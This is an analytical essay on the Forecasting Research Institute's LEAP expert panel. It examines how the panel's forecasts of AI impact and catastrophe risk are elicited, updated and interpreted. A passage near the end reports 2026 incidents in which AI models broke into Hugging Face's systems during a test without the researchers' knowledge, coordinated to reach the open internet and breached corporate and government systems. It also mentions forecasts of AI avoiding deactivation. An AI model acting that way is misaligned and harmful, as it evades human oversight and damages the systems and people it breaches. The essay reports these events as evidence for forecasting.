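The scenarios concern what AI can do reliably and at a reasonable cost, whether or not people choose to use it. No outside body will announce in 2030 which scenario came true, so FRI plans to let the panel decide by a vote. Panelists had to forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert's answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. (FRI used averages here because medians might not add up to 100%.)

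When FRI published the results in November 2025, it reported these figures as the chance of each scenario. Readers soon objected that panelists had forecast shares of a vote, not probabilities. Someone who answers 23% may think there is a 23% chance that everyone votes for rapid progress, or may be certain that 23% of the panel will.

A careful forecaster's predicted vote share for a scenario can differ from the probability she gives it. Suppose Marta thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The vote share she should expect is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. FRI scores this question by squared error, so 26% is also her best answer.

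Few people are likely to do this calculation during a survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question. FRI corrected its announcement on 25 November, and the white paper soon afterwards, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress. The correction fixes the description, but nobody knows how many panelists gave a probability instead of the share FRI had asked for.

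FRI defended the voting method, saying that it makes it possible to score a question that would otherwise have no clear answer, and to reward accuracy. It also lets someone who would call progress rapid whatever happens report separately what their peers are likely to say. FRI added that the mistake did not affect the white paper's five main findings, each of which rests on several questions. That is fair, but the scenario question was the panel's most direct question about the overall pace of AI progress, and the critics were right that its answers are hard to interpret.

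The question is especially poor at detecting changes of mind. A panelist who raises their answer for rapid progress in a later wave may expect faster progress, expect their peers to be more easily impressed, or have misunderstood the question earlier. The result also depends on who is still on the panel in 2030, and FRI's commitment to at least three years of surveys runs only to mid-2028.

Readers also criticised the choice of scenarios. One thought that even the slow scenario required very optimistic progress by 2030, and noted that panelists could not say that AI would fall short of it. An author replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. FRI agreed to make clear that the results show which of the three scenarios panelists considered the best match.

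The reply answers the objection about missing options, but the slow category still covers a wide range of outcomes. A panelist who once expected AI to stagnate and now expects household robots by 2030 could vote for slow progress both times, despite having changed their mind considerably. The disagreement over whether AI had already reached the slow scenario also suggests that panelists will disagree in 2030 about which scenario has occurred.

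### What the panel was meant to find out

FRI built LEAP mainly to give policymakers a clear picture of what different experts expect from AI. Murphy and colleagues also plan to score the forecasts as questions resolve, and to check whether people who forecast the near future accurately have different expectations for the distant future. FRI's 2022 tournament found no such link. LEAP should allow a better test because its panelists answer all or nearly all of the questions.

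Murphy and colleagues also planned to track changes of mind. From the second year onwards, they intended to repeat many earlier questions, such as the Millennium Prize question, and compare the answers for individuals and for the whole panel. They also wanted to know how progress on major benchmarks would change people's views of AI's longer-run effects. The first question the Forecasting Research Institute repeated was another one from Wave 1, on how AI's impact on society by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies.

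Unlike in its tournament, FRI does not put panelists in teams or ask them to debate. But it publishes the results of each wave, so some panelists may simply move towards the published median.

Murphy and colleagues also planned to look for "schools of thought", groups of panelists who give similar answers to many questions, and then to find cruxes between them. By a crux they mean a near-term question on which two schools make very different forecasts. If one school thinks an event is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely, an outsider who trusted them equally should favour the first school by four to one if the event happens. This is close to Tetlock's reputational bets, and it shows whose view of AI is doing better. Unlike the cruxes in FRI's 2023 collaboration, the answer to such a question need not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

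LEAP's stated aims therefore included observing how panelists' views change, but not testing whether they change as the panelists had predicted. FRI did plan some conditional forecasts of how employment would grow if AI progress turned out to be slow, moderate or rapid. If it asks about employment again once the pace of progress is clearer, it could compare the predicted and observed updates. It could not yet do the same for catastrophe, because it did not ask panelists for a risk estimate in LEAP's first three waves. FRI did most of its research on AI risk in separate projects.

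## 2026: What changed when the panel was asked the same question again

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panelists how large an effect AI will have had on society by 2040. It asked them again about nine months later in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. FRI's report on Wave 8 is titled *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but the update it describes is to the panel's forecasts of AI's impact. The report gives no earlier answers to compare with the panel's forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive.

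Panelists rated AI on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. It has ten levels, and these are the top four:

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

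Each panelist divided 100% among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person. If Marta gives 30% to Level 7, 50% to Level 8 and 20% to Level 9, her expected level is 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.9.

### How far the answers moved

The matched sample contains 264 experts and superforecasters, roughly two-thirds of the 399 who took part in the first three waves. FRI also matched members of the public.

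| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most panelists stayed close to their first answer. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of the 264 panelists (about 195 people) moved by one level or less. Another 15% (about 40) rose by more than a level, meaning they became much more impressed by AI's prospects, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a level.

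The large changes alone are weak evidence of a rise. If large rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 29 would occur more than a fifth of the time.

The averages are better evidence because they also count small changes. FRI's summary gives no standard errors, but the shares allow a rough estimate. If individual changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 levels. The standard error of the average change would then be about 0.06 for the roughly 210 experts in the matched sample and about 0.12 for the roughly 54 superforecasters. Each group's average rose by about three times its standard error, so chance differences between people are unlikely to explain either rise. But the superforecasters' rise exceeds the experts' by only 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

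These estimates could be too optimistic. A bell curve with those shares would have an average rise of only 0.08, while the average for the two groups combined was about 0.24. There must have been many rises of less than a level, or a few very large ones. If a few large changes pushed the standard deviation up to 1.5, the experts' rise would be slightly less than two standard errors, which is much less convincing. The full distribution of changes would settle this. It would not be the first time that a LEAP summary left out something important, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which argues that the full report on Wave 5 tells a very different story from FRI's post about it. (Good Judgment runs a forecasting platform and selects superforecasters from it, so it has an interest in that wave's subject, when AI will outperform them.)

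### Which levels gained

Judging by the published figures, the average rise of 0.20 more likely reflects fewer experts expecting AI to matter only as much as credit cards than experts taking the most extreme outcomes more seriously.

A person's expected level is the sum of the chances they give to AI reaching at least Level 1, at least Level 2, and so on up to Level 10, so a change in the expected level is the sum of the changes in those ten chances. In Wave 1, according to Murphy and colleagues, experts gave a 32% chance that AI would reach at least Level 9. In Wave 8 they gave 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, for a total of 35%. That three-point increase accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.20 rise in the expected level. A higher chance of Level 10 can account for at most another 0.11, and only if experts gave it no chance in 2025. At least 0.06 must therefore come from greater confidence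 that AI will reach Level 8 or some lower level.

The calculation is approximate because the 32% and 35% come from all the experts in each wave, while the 0.20 comes only from those who answered twice. But the matched sample supports the same conclusion. The share of matched experts who thought Level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The outcome superforecasters most often thought likeliest was Level 7 in 2025, chosen by 38%, and Level 8 in 2026, chosen by 43%.

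### Forecasts that events overtook

Between the two surveys, AI systems did better on some tests than the panel had expected. In Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked what the best AI score would be on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. Because the question is about the highest score achieved, the answer can no longer be below 33%.

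That 33% is less impressive than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems and each is worth almost seven points. The 2026 forecast of 14% therefore amounted to a guess that the best model would solve about two. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five. When FRI asked the question, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three. The reader concluded that AI's overall abilities had improved less than the scores suggest, but comparing one model with four combined understates the gain, since the best single model went from one problem to five.

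Some panelists had less reason to be surprised than others, since a quarter of the superforecasters had expected a record of at least 60% by 2030.

AI had nearly reached one of the experts' Wave 8 forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. The median expert forecast was that the longest software task AI would complete with 80% success by then would be 3.4 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts'.

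The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028, and the public in 2037. The experts' two medians imply a sharp slowdown. The measure would have to double about every seven months to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but only about every three years to rise from 3.4 to 8 hours by 2030. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the measure's recent doubling time at 4.2 months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours before the end of 2026.

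New evidence on two of LEAP's mathematics questions also arrived, but too late to affect the answers in Wave 8. In 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath's first three tiers of difficulty, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected edition of the harder fourth tier, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). Epoch AI had made the corrections. A system that solves nearly all the hardest problems should easily exceed 75% on the easier ones, but how LEAP resolves the questions still depends on the version of the test named in its rules.

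The Millennium Prize question is less clear. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the prize problems. In October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, The Next Web, October 2026). OpenAI warns that the results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors. Even if the claim is a full solution, the Clay Institute's two-year wait would rule out a prize before September 2028. Panelists who thought the rules required a prize would then still be right about the 2027 date, but because of the waiting period rather than any limit on what AI can do.

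This question could become a good test of whether panelists follow their own stated reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that several forecasters, explaining their 2025 forecasts, pointed out that AI solved less than 10% of FrontierMath's fourth tier. Anyone who gave a low chance of a Millennium Prize solution for that reason should now give a higher one. If they keep the same forecast and cite some other obstacle, they start to look like the political advisers who drew the same lesson whatever happened.

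### Possible reasons for the rise

Perhaps the panelists expected more from AI in 2026 because they had seen it do better than they had forecast. This would fit the timing, at least for the programming result, and would help explain why the forecasts of the public, who probably follow benchmarks less closely, changed the least. The Mythos measurement can't have affected many answers, because METR published it only three days before the survey closed.

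But FRI did not ask panelists in 2025 how a particular result would change their view of AI's impact, and it had not yet asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro. There is therefore no predicted update to compare with the observed update of 0.20 levels. FRI could still check whether the people with the lowest programming forecasts in Wave 4 raised their expected level the most by Wave 8, but outsiders cannot, because the published figures describe each question separately.

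General news about AI could have had the same effect, and it is hard to separate from the test results. Anthropic held back the release of Mythos, the model that did so well on METR's measure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panelists in the next wave treated that decision as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable. A panelist who became more impressed in April might have been reacting to the model's abilities, the company's caution or the press coverage of both. The whole panel lived through the same nine months, so there is no comparison group that missed the news.

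Influence from other panelists explains the superforecasters' change better than the experts'. FRI published the first results in November 2025, and by the following spring the superforecasters' average had risen to 7.89, almost the same as the experts' 2025 average of 7.86. This rise is consistent with superforecasters moving towards the published expert view, but also with their having underestimated AI and corrected themselves. The experts already had the highest average of the three groups, so moving towards the others would have lowered it. Colleagues outside the panel may still have influenced them.

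If panelists were copying one another, their answers should also have become more similar. FRI could test this by comparing the spread of expected levels in the two waves, but its summary gives only averages and the most common choices.

The survey itself may have contributed to the change. Wave 8 also asked panelists when AGI might arrive and what could enable or block it, which might have brought ambitious futures to mind. By then, many had also spent months answering LEAP's questions about AI. Members of the public were surveyed too, but their answers barely changed, so these effects would have to be stronger for experts and superforecasters. That is possible, since both groups spend longer on each survey.

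The scale's labels are also open to interpretation. FRI's Wave 8 report uses agriculture as its example of a technology of the millennium, whereas Murphy and colleagues use the printing press and the Industrial Revolution. A person thinking of the printing press will probably put AI at Level 9 more readily than one thinking of agriculture. Someone who thought of the printing press in one wave and agriculture in the other could therefore change their answer by a level without changing their view of AI. The confusion over LEAP's three scenarios, which the blogger titotal analyses in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, could produce false changes in the same way.

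Random noise is a poor explanation for the average rise but could account for most of the individual changes. Dividing 100% among ten levels is hard, and few people would give identical answers nine months apart even if nothing had happened. If no panelist's real view changed, but each answer differed from that view by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.6 levels, about 26% of people would appear to move by more than a level, which is the share FRI observed. Moving 20 percentage points from Level 7 to Level 10 would shift Marta's answer by 0.6 levels.

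Such errors would largely cancel in the average, so the rise in the group's expected level could be real even if most of the large individual moves were not. Many of the 40 or so people who rose by more than a level may therefore not have changed their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated surveys of one panel may help to separate real updating from noise and show who updates most appropriately. Two answers per person are too few for that, because it takes at least a third to tell a random error from a real change.

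The panelists' written explanations might help show why their forecasts changed. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, participants' stated reasons showed that attention from policymakers had moved some people more than any argument. FRI could compare what the panelists whose forecasts changed most wrote in each wave. A panelist who cites the same obstacles as before but gives very different numbers has probably made an error in one of the two surveys, and one who mentions a specific result at least believes that it mattered. But the cause was uncertain even in the survey about the novice biology trial, which followed a single result over three months.

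### Why more impact need not mean more risk

The scale measures how much a technology changes society, for better or worse. Either a cure for most diseases or a war fought with autonomous weapons could put AI at a high level.

The same rise in expected level can also change a risk estimate by very different amounts. Suppose Marta gives Level 10 a 10% chance, thinks that half of those futures end in catastrophe, and sees no risk at the lower levels. If we ignore the difference between 2040 and 2100, her risk estimate is 5%. If she moves 20 percentage points from Level 7 to Level 8, her expected level rises by 0.20 and her risk estimate stays at 5%. If she instead moves 10 points from Level 8 to Level 10, her expected level also rises by 0.20, but her risk estimate doubles to 10%.

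The experts' average also rose by 0.20. Much of that rise seems to have come from the middle of the scale, so the first case may be closer to what happened. But a panelist who sees danger in Level 8 and Level 9 futures would have reason to worry more after either change, and FRI's question does not measure how many panelists think that way.

Superforecasters had the largest measured rise in expected impact and were also the most optimistic about the direction of that impact. In Wave 8, 69.8% of them expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public.

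The panel also expects faster progress to bring large benefits. In Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the median expert forecast a US life expectancy of 95 years in 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The forecasts of annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 were 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* adds that forecasters expected global life satisfaction to barely change in either case. So someone who became more confident of rapid progress could raise their forecast of AI's impact mainly because they expected fewer people to die of disease.

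FRI asked about catastrophe separately in Wave 9, a few weeks after the repeated question, so those answers cannot show whether anyone's risk estimate had risen since 2025. FRI's summary of Wave 10 does not mention a repeated question on either subject.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also started collecting risk forecasts from language models, which it can update much more often than forecasts from people. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard, launched in September, that tracks the estimates of a group of leading models almost in real time. However, developers replace these models frequently. If a new model gives a higher risk estimate than the one it replaces, the group's estimate will rise even without bad news, just as a survey average can change when different people answer.

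## 2026: Risk forecasts tied to the pace of AI progress

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked LEAP's panelists how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panelists also gave two conditional forecasts, one assuming slow AI progress to 2030 and the other assuming rapid progress.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
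|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' figures come from *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. It also reports that both groups' estimates roughly doubled when the forecasters assumed rapid AI progress. Doubling the superforecasters' 2.4% gives about 5% by 2100, half the experts' figure.

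The experts put the risk five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, both by 2050 and by 2100. Almost all the extra risk seems to come from AI. The median expert put the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10% with no assumption about AI, and at 15% with rapid progress. Subtracting the risk from AI leaves 5 percentage points in both cases. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each person attributed to AI. The median expert's share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

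In the 2022 tournament, which used the same threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, the median AI expert gave 12% and the median superforecaster 2.13%. The superforecasters' median has barely changed since then, while the experts' has fallen by more than half. But LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, while the 12% came from AI specialists, some of whom may have joined a tournament on existential risk because they were already worried. The fall may therefore be due more to the different mix of experts than to experts changing their minds.

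### What the panel's answers predict

Suppose Nadia, an invented panelist, gives the experts' median risk estimates for 2100: 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For simplicity, suppose she considers these the only two possibilities and thinks rapid progress is 25% likely. Her overall estimate is then 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. Rapid progress should raise it by 6 points, to 10%, and slow progress should lower it by 2 points, to 2%.

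These targets need a small correction if researchers ask her again in 2031, because her original forecasts included some risk of a catastrophe by the end of 2030, and she will then know that none happened. With rapid progress, she forecast a 1% risk by 2030 and 10% by 2100, so in 2031 she should say (10% − 1%) / (100% − 1%), or about 9.1%. After slow progress, she should say about 1.9%. A researcher who expected exactly 10% after rapid progress would find her answer almost a percentage point too low, even if she had updated perfectly.

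The missing moderate scenario matters more. Suppose Nadia gives slow progress a 25% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 25%, and puts the risk after moderate progress at 4%. Her overall estimate is 5%, the same as the expert median. Rapid progress should raise her estimate by 5 points and slow progress should lower it by 3, but moderate progress, which she thinks most likely, should lower it by only 1 point.

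Rosenberg and colleagues used a scale to rank cruxes in 2023. On that scale, learning the pace of progress would score about 8% of the maximum for Nadia in the two-scenario version and about 4% in the three-scenario version. By this rough measure, the pace of progress is about as good a crux as the typical participant found that year after weeks of looking, but learning it would leave most of Nadia's uncertainty unresolved.

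The weights in both versions are invented. LEAP's Wave 1 figures for the three scenarios can't replace them, because those are forecasts of a vote.

### Why medians cannot stand in for one person's answers

Nadia is useful for showing the arithmetic, but there may be nobody like her on the panel. The median for slow progress and the median for rapid progress can come from different people. Take three invented experts who all think rapid progress is 25% likely and slow progress 75% likely:

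| | After slow progress | After rapid progress | Difference | Estimate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.1% | 10% | 9.9 points | 2.6% |
| Ben | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 2.25% |
| Chen | 12% | 14% | 2 points | 12.5% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 2 points | 2.6% |

The two medians match the real panel's figures for 2100 and are 8 points apart. But each person's own two answers typically differ by only 2 points, and none of the three people has a difference of 8. The median current estimate is 2.6%, while applying Nadia's formula to the medians would give 4%.

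If AI progress is rapid and Ben raises his forecast from 2.25% to 3%, he has updated exactly as much as he predicted. A researcher who used the group medians as Ben's predicted update would conclude that he had ignored the news. Ada could raise her forecast from 2.6% to 8.6%, the same 6-point rise as Nadia's, and still have updated less than she predicted.

FRI can avoid this problem because it has each person's answers. It already calculated AI's share of total risk for each person before taking the median, and it could calculate and publish the differences between the two scenarios the same way.

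### Why a conditional difference is not a causal effect

The experts could give forecasts of 2% and 10% without believing that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an example from politics to explain why conditional forecasts don't necessarily describe cause and effect. Suppose forecasters say in 2025 that a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. This forecast could be right even if the Democrats do the economy no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and would probably last into 2027.

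The same could be true of AI. Imagine that the danger comes entirely from a race between rival powers, in which everyone neglects safety. The risk is 11% if there is a race and 1% if there isn't, whatever the pace of progress. But a race makes rapid progress much more likely, so that 90% of the futures with rapid progress include one, against 10% of the futures with slow progress. The conditional forecasts are then

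rapid: 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

slow: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These figures match the experts' medians, but in this imaginary world a law that slowed AI without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

The panelists probably believe that at least part of the difference is causal. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. But their forecasts don't show how much of the 8 points they would attribute to this.

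The conditional forecast is the right one for measuring updates. If Nadia learns that progress was rapid, she also learns that a race was probably under way, and she should take both into account. But she may also learn why progress was fast or slow, and her 2% was an average over all the possible reasons. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower development, and that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models over safety concerns. If progress to 2030 is slow because companies found their systems too dangerous to continue, Nadia might reasonably end up well above 2%, whereas she might end up below it if the methods stopped working.

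Researchers could ask for more detailed forecasts, such as separate ones for rapid progress with and without a race. FRI staff told Astral Codex Ten that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts like these. But ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. AI systems could answer them all, though FRI found about a year earlier that the models at the time were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. FRI is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

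### How much disagreement would survive

Experts could still disagree about AI's effects even if they knew how fast it would progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the disagreement about the US economy would remain if the pace of AI progress were known. They surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents forecast measures such as economic growth and labour-force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work) for 2030 and 2050, first without assumptions and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

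The economists also gave the probability of each scenario directly, so the study avoids the confusion over LEAP's vote. On average, they put the combined probability of moderate and rapid progress at 61.4%.

With all these answers, researchers can do a *variance decomposition*, which divides the spread of forecasts between its sources. Two invented economists, forecasting annual growth in 2050, show the idea:

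| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if slow | Growth if rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 20% | 2% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Omar | 40% | 2% | 7% | 4.0% |

Omar's and Lena's forecasts differ by 1.8 points. If Omar accepted Lena's view of the pace of AI progress but kept his own view of its effects, his forecast would fall to 3.0%, 0.8 points from hers. If he instead accepted only her view of the effects, his forecast would fall to 2.4%, 0.2 points from hers. They disagree mainly about what rapid progress would do.

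Karger and colleagues find the same pattern among the experts they surveyed, whose disagreement about long-run economic outcomes comes mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from different beliefs about how soon it will arrive. They contrast this with Cunningham's earlier argument that the pace of AI progress was the main source of disagreement. They also find much more disagreement within each group than between the groups, so comparing group medians would miss most of it.

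Even if the experts agreed on the probabilities of the three scenarios, most of their disagreement about the economy would remain. Learning which scenario happened could even increase it. If progress is rapid, the gap between Lena's and Omar's growth forecasts widens from 1.8 percentage points to 4. If progress is slow, both expect 2% growth and the gap disappears.

Similarly, the economists' forecasts cluster fairly tightly when they assume no particular pace of AI progress, but spread out under rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, their headline forecasts for 2050 are growth of 3.5% a year and a fall in labour-force participation from 62% to 55%, though they are much less sure of these than of their forecasts without that assumption.

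Some evidence suggests that this also applies to forecasts of catastrophe. In Wave 9, the experts' and superforecasters' medians for 2100 were 2.6 points apart without assumptions. Assuming rapid progress would put them about 5 points apart if the superforecasters' estimate doubled. The ratio would stay at about two to one, so assuming a particular pace of progress doesn't seem to bring the groups closer in either absolute or relative terms. Similarly, superforecasters in METR's 2025 pilot survey still gave extreme events very low probabilities after supposing that AI progress had sped up threefold.

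The beliefs of the 2023 skeptics suggest the opposite. Many of them expected AI to become dangerous eventually, but only long after 2100. Their dispute is almost entirely about the pace of progress, so rapid progress by 2030 would remove their main reason for a low estimate. Economists who expect modest growth from even very capable AI have no comparable reason to change their minds.

The decomposition would also be harder to interpret for catastrophe. If nine experts put the risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 40%, the tenth accounts for 90% of the variance. That one person's estimates would mostly determine whether pace or effects seemed to matter more. Estimates this high are not unusual in the public debate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. Taking logarithms of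 the estimates would reduce the tenth expert's influence, but it would also give a lot of weight to the difference between 0.01% and 0.1%, which a respondent may hardly have thought about.

Economists can also draw on long records of growth, employment and earlier technologies. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two critics of such estimates, argues that existential risk forecasts have no validated model or method behind them, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast that policymakers see. One of the two critics advises LEAP and thinks it extremely valuable, so they object to forecasts of existential risk in particular. Their objection applies somewhat less to the catastrophe forecasts in Wave 9, because wars and epidemics have killed a large share of humanity before.

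If the critics are right, disagreement about the effects of AI should be larger for catastrophe than for the economy, because there is less evidence to limit it. Most of the disagreement about catastrophe would then probably remain too, but this is an inference from weak evidence. FRI could test it by decomposing the Wave 9 forecasts if it also had each panelist's probabilities for the three scenarios.

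### Risk questions that could resolve sooner

The panel will not learn the pace of progress until the end of 2030. Three narrower questions related to AI risk could resolve before then, but none appears to have resolved yes by October 2026.

| Event | Forecasts of a yes | What is known by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% (concerned) and 1% (skeptics) by 2030, made in 2023 | No such finding has come to light |
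| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% (experts) and 70% (superforecasters) by 2050 | No event clearly meets either threshold |
| The US, UK or EU restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds | 50% (experts and superforecasters) by 2030 | A US directive in June 2026 came too late to count |

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. According to insider.gr, other developers then disclosed similar incidents, and OpenAI and METR described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. The Harvard Gazette reports that agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the US and Australia in 2026.

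These incidents are evidence that AI agents can get past barriers and work together in ways nobody intended. But the 2023 question requires METR or a similar project to conclude that the most advanced models have all three abilities. A break-in alone doesn't establish that they do, though an investigation of one could contribute to that conclusion.

The concerned participants should have changed their forecast of a yes anyway. Someone who gave 25% in the spring of 2023, and thought a yes equally likely at any time up to the end of 2030, should be at about 15% by October 2026 if they had learned only that a yes had not yet happened. Most of them probably expected a yes to become more likely as AI improved, so their forecasts should have fallen less. The incidents are also a reason to raise the forecast. A forecast still at 25% could therefore combine a fall due to the passage of time with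 an equal rise due to the incidents.

The 2026 breaches do not seem to have come anywhere near the thresholds for the harm event. To qualify, a single event would have to kill 50 people or do almost five times as much damage as all the cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025, when victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion. The Harvard Gazette treats the first major AI-enabled tragedy as still to come. It describes a study from Harvard's Belfer Center that uses lower thresholds, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, but counts only terrorism. A terrorist attack that did $5 billion of damage and killed nobody would therefore count in that study but not for LEAP, while a failure of an AI-run power grid that killed 60 people would count only for LEAP.

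The panelists thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes, followed by military systems. Military cases may be the hardest to judge, since people can disagree about whether AI caused an attack or only helped to plan it.

Few panelists should be surprised if no such event happens in 2026. Both groups thought that if one happens by 2050, there is only a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62%, which implies a chance by 2031 of about 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%.

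Superforecasters thought a harm event more likely than the experts did, but a catastrophe less likely. These views are compatible, and together the two forecasts imply how much a harm event should change each group's estimate of catastrophe. An AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would also be a harm event, so the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, given a harm event by 2050, is the probability of a catastrophe divided by the probability of a harm event. This is 2% / 62%, or 3.2%, for the experts and 0.88% / 70%, or 1.3%, for the superforecasters. Based on these medians, learning that a harm event will happen by 2050 should raise the estimated chance of a catastrophe by only about 1.2 percentage points for the experts and 0.4 for the superforecasters.

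An event in the next year or two might have a larger effect than this, because it would come earlier than most panelists expect. It might also lower some estimates, since some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

On 12 June 2026, two days after Wave 9 closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. LEAP's question on release restrictions covers only government restrictions on a system's initial public release. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the directive because Anthropic had already released both models. It said it would watch whether government action over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and related models qualified.

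OpenAI's training pause doesn't count either, because no government imposed it. Panelists who expected a late restriction had argued that such voluntary restraint replaces government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than stop its publication. The June directive fits the second argument well. Panelists who expected an early restriction thought the first opportunity might come in August 2026, when the EU gained new powers under Article 93 of its AI Act.

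The median expert gave a 25% chance of a restriction by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Although the directive did not resolve the question, it is evidence that the US government will act quickly against a model it considers dangerous. Panelists whose risk estimates depend on whether governments will act have good reason to change them now, while those who were waiting for the question to resolve might reasonably have left theirs unchanged. Nobody has published what either group expected to do.

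Wave 9 also asked about the cybercrime losses that the FBI reports each year. The median expert expected losses of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. A reported total of $31 billion for 2026 would be some evidence of rapid progress. But the total doubled between 2022 and 2025, so a high figure could also just continue that trend.

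### No second answer yet

FRI does not appear to have published a wave that repeats the catastrophe question. Wave 10 was about the benefits of AI, and Wave 8 repeated a question about AI's impact on society. There is therefore no observed change in the panel's estimates of catastrophe to compare with any prediction. But the panel answered Wave 9 before OpenAI's disclosure in July, so FRI has a baseline from before most of the public alarm about AI agents.

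The only newer figures come from AI models. On 10 September, the median forecast of the four models behind the Forecasting Research Institute's automated dashboard was a 6% probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, compared with the experts' 2% in Wave 9. FRI describes the panel's question as similar, but the difference between the two figures does not show that forecasters changed their views, because the models were not part of Wave 9. The individual models' estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%.

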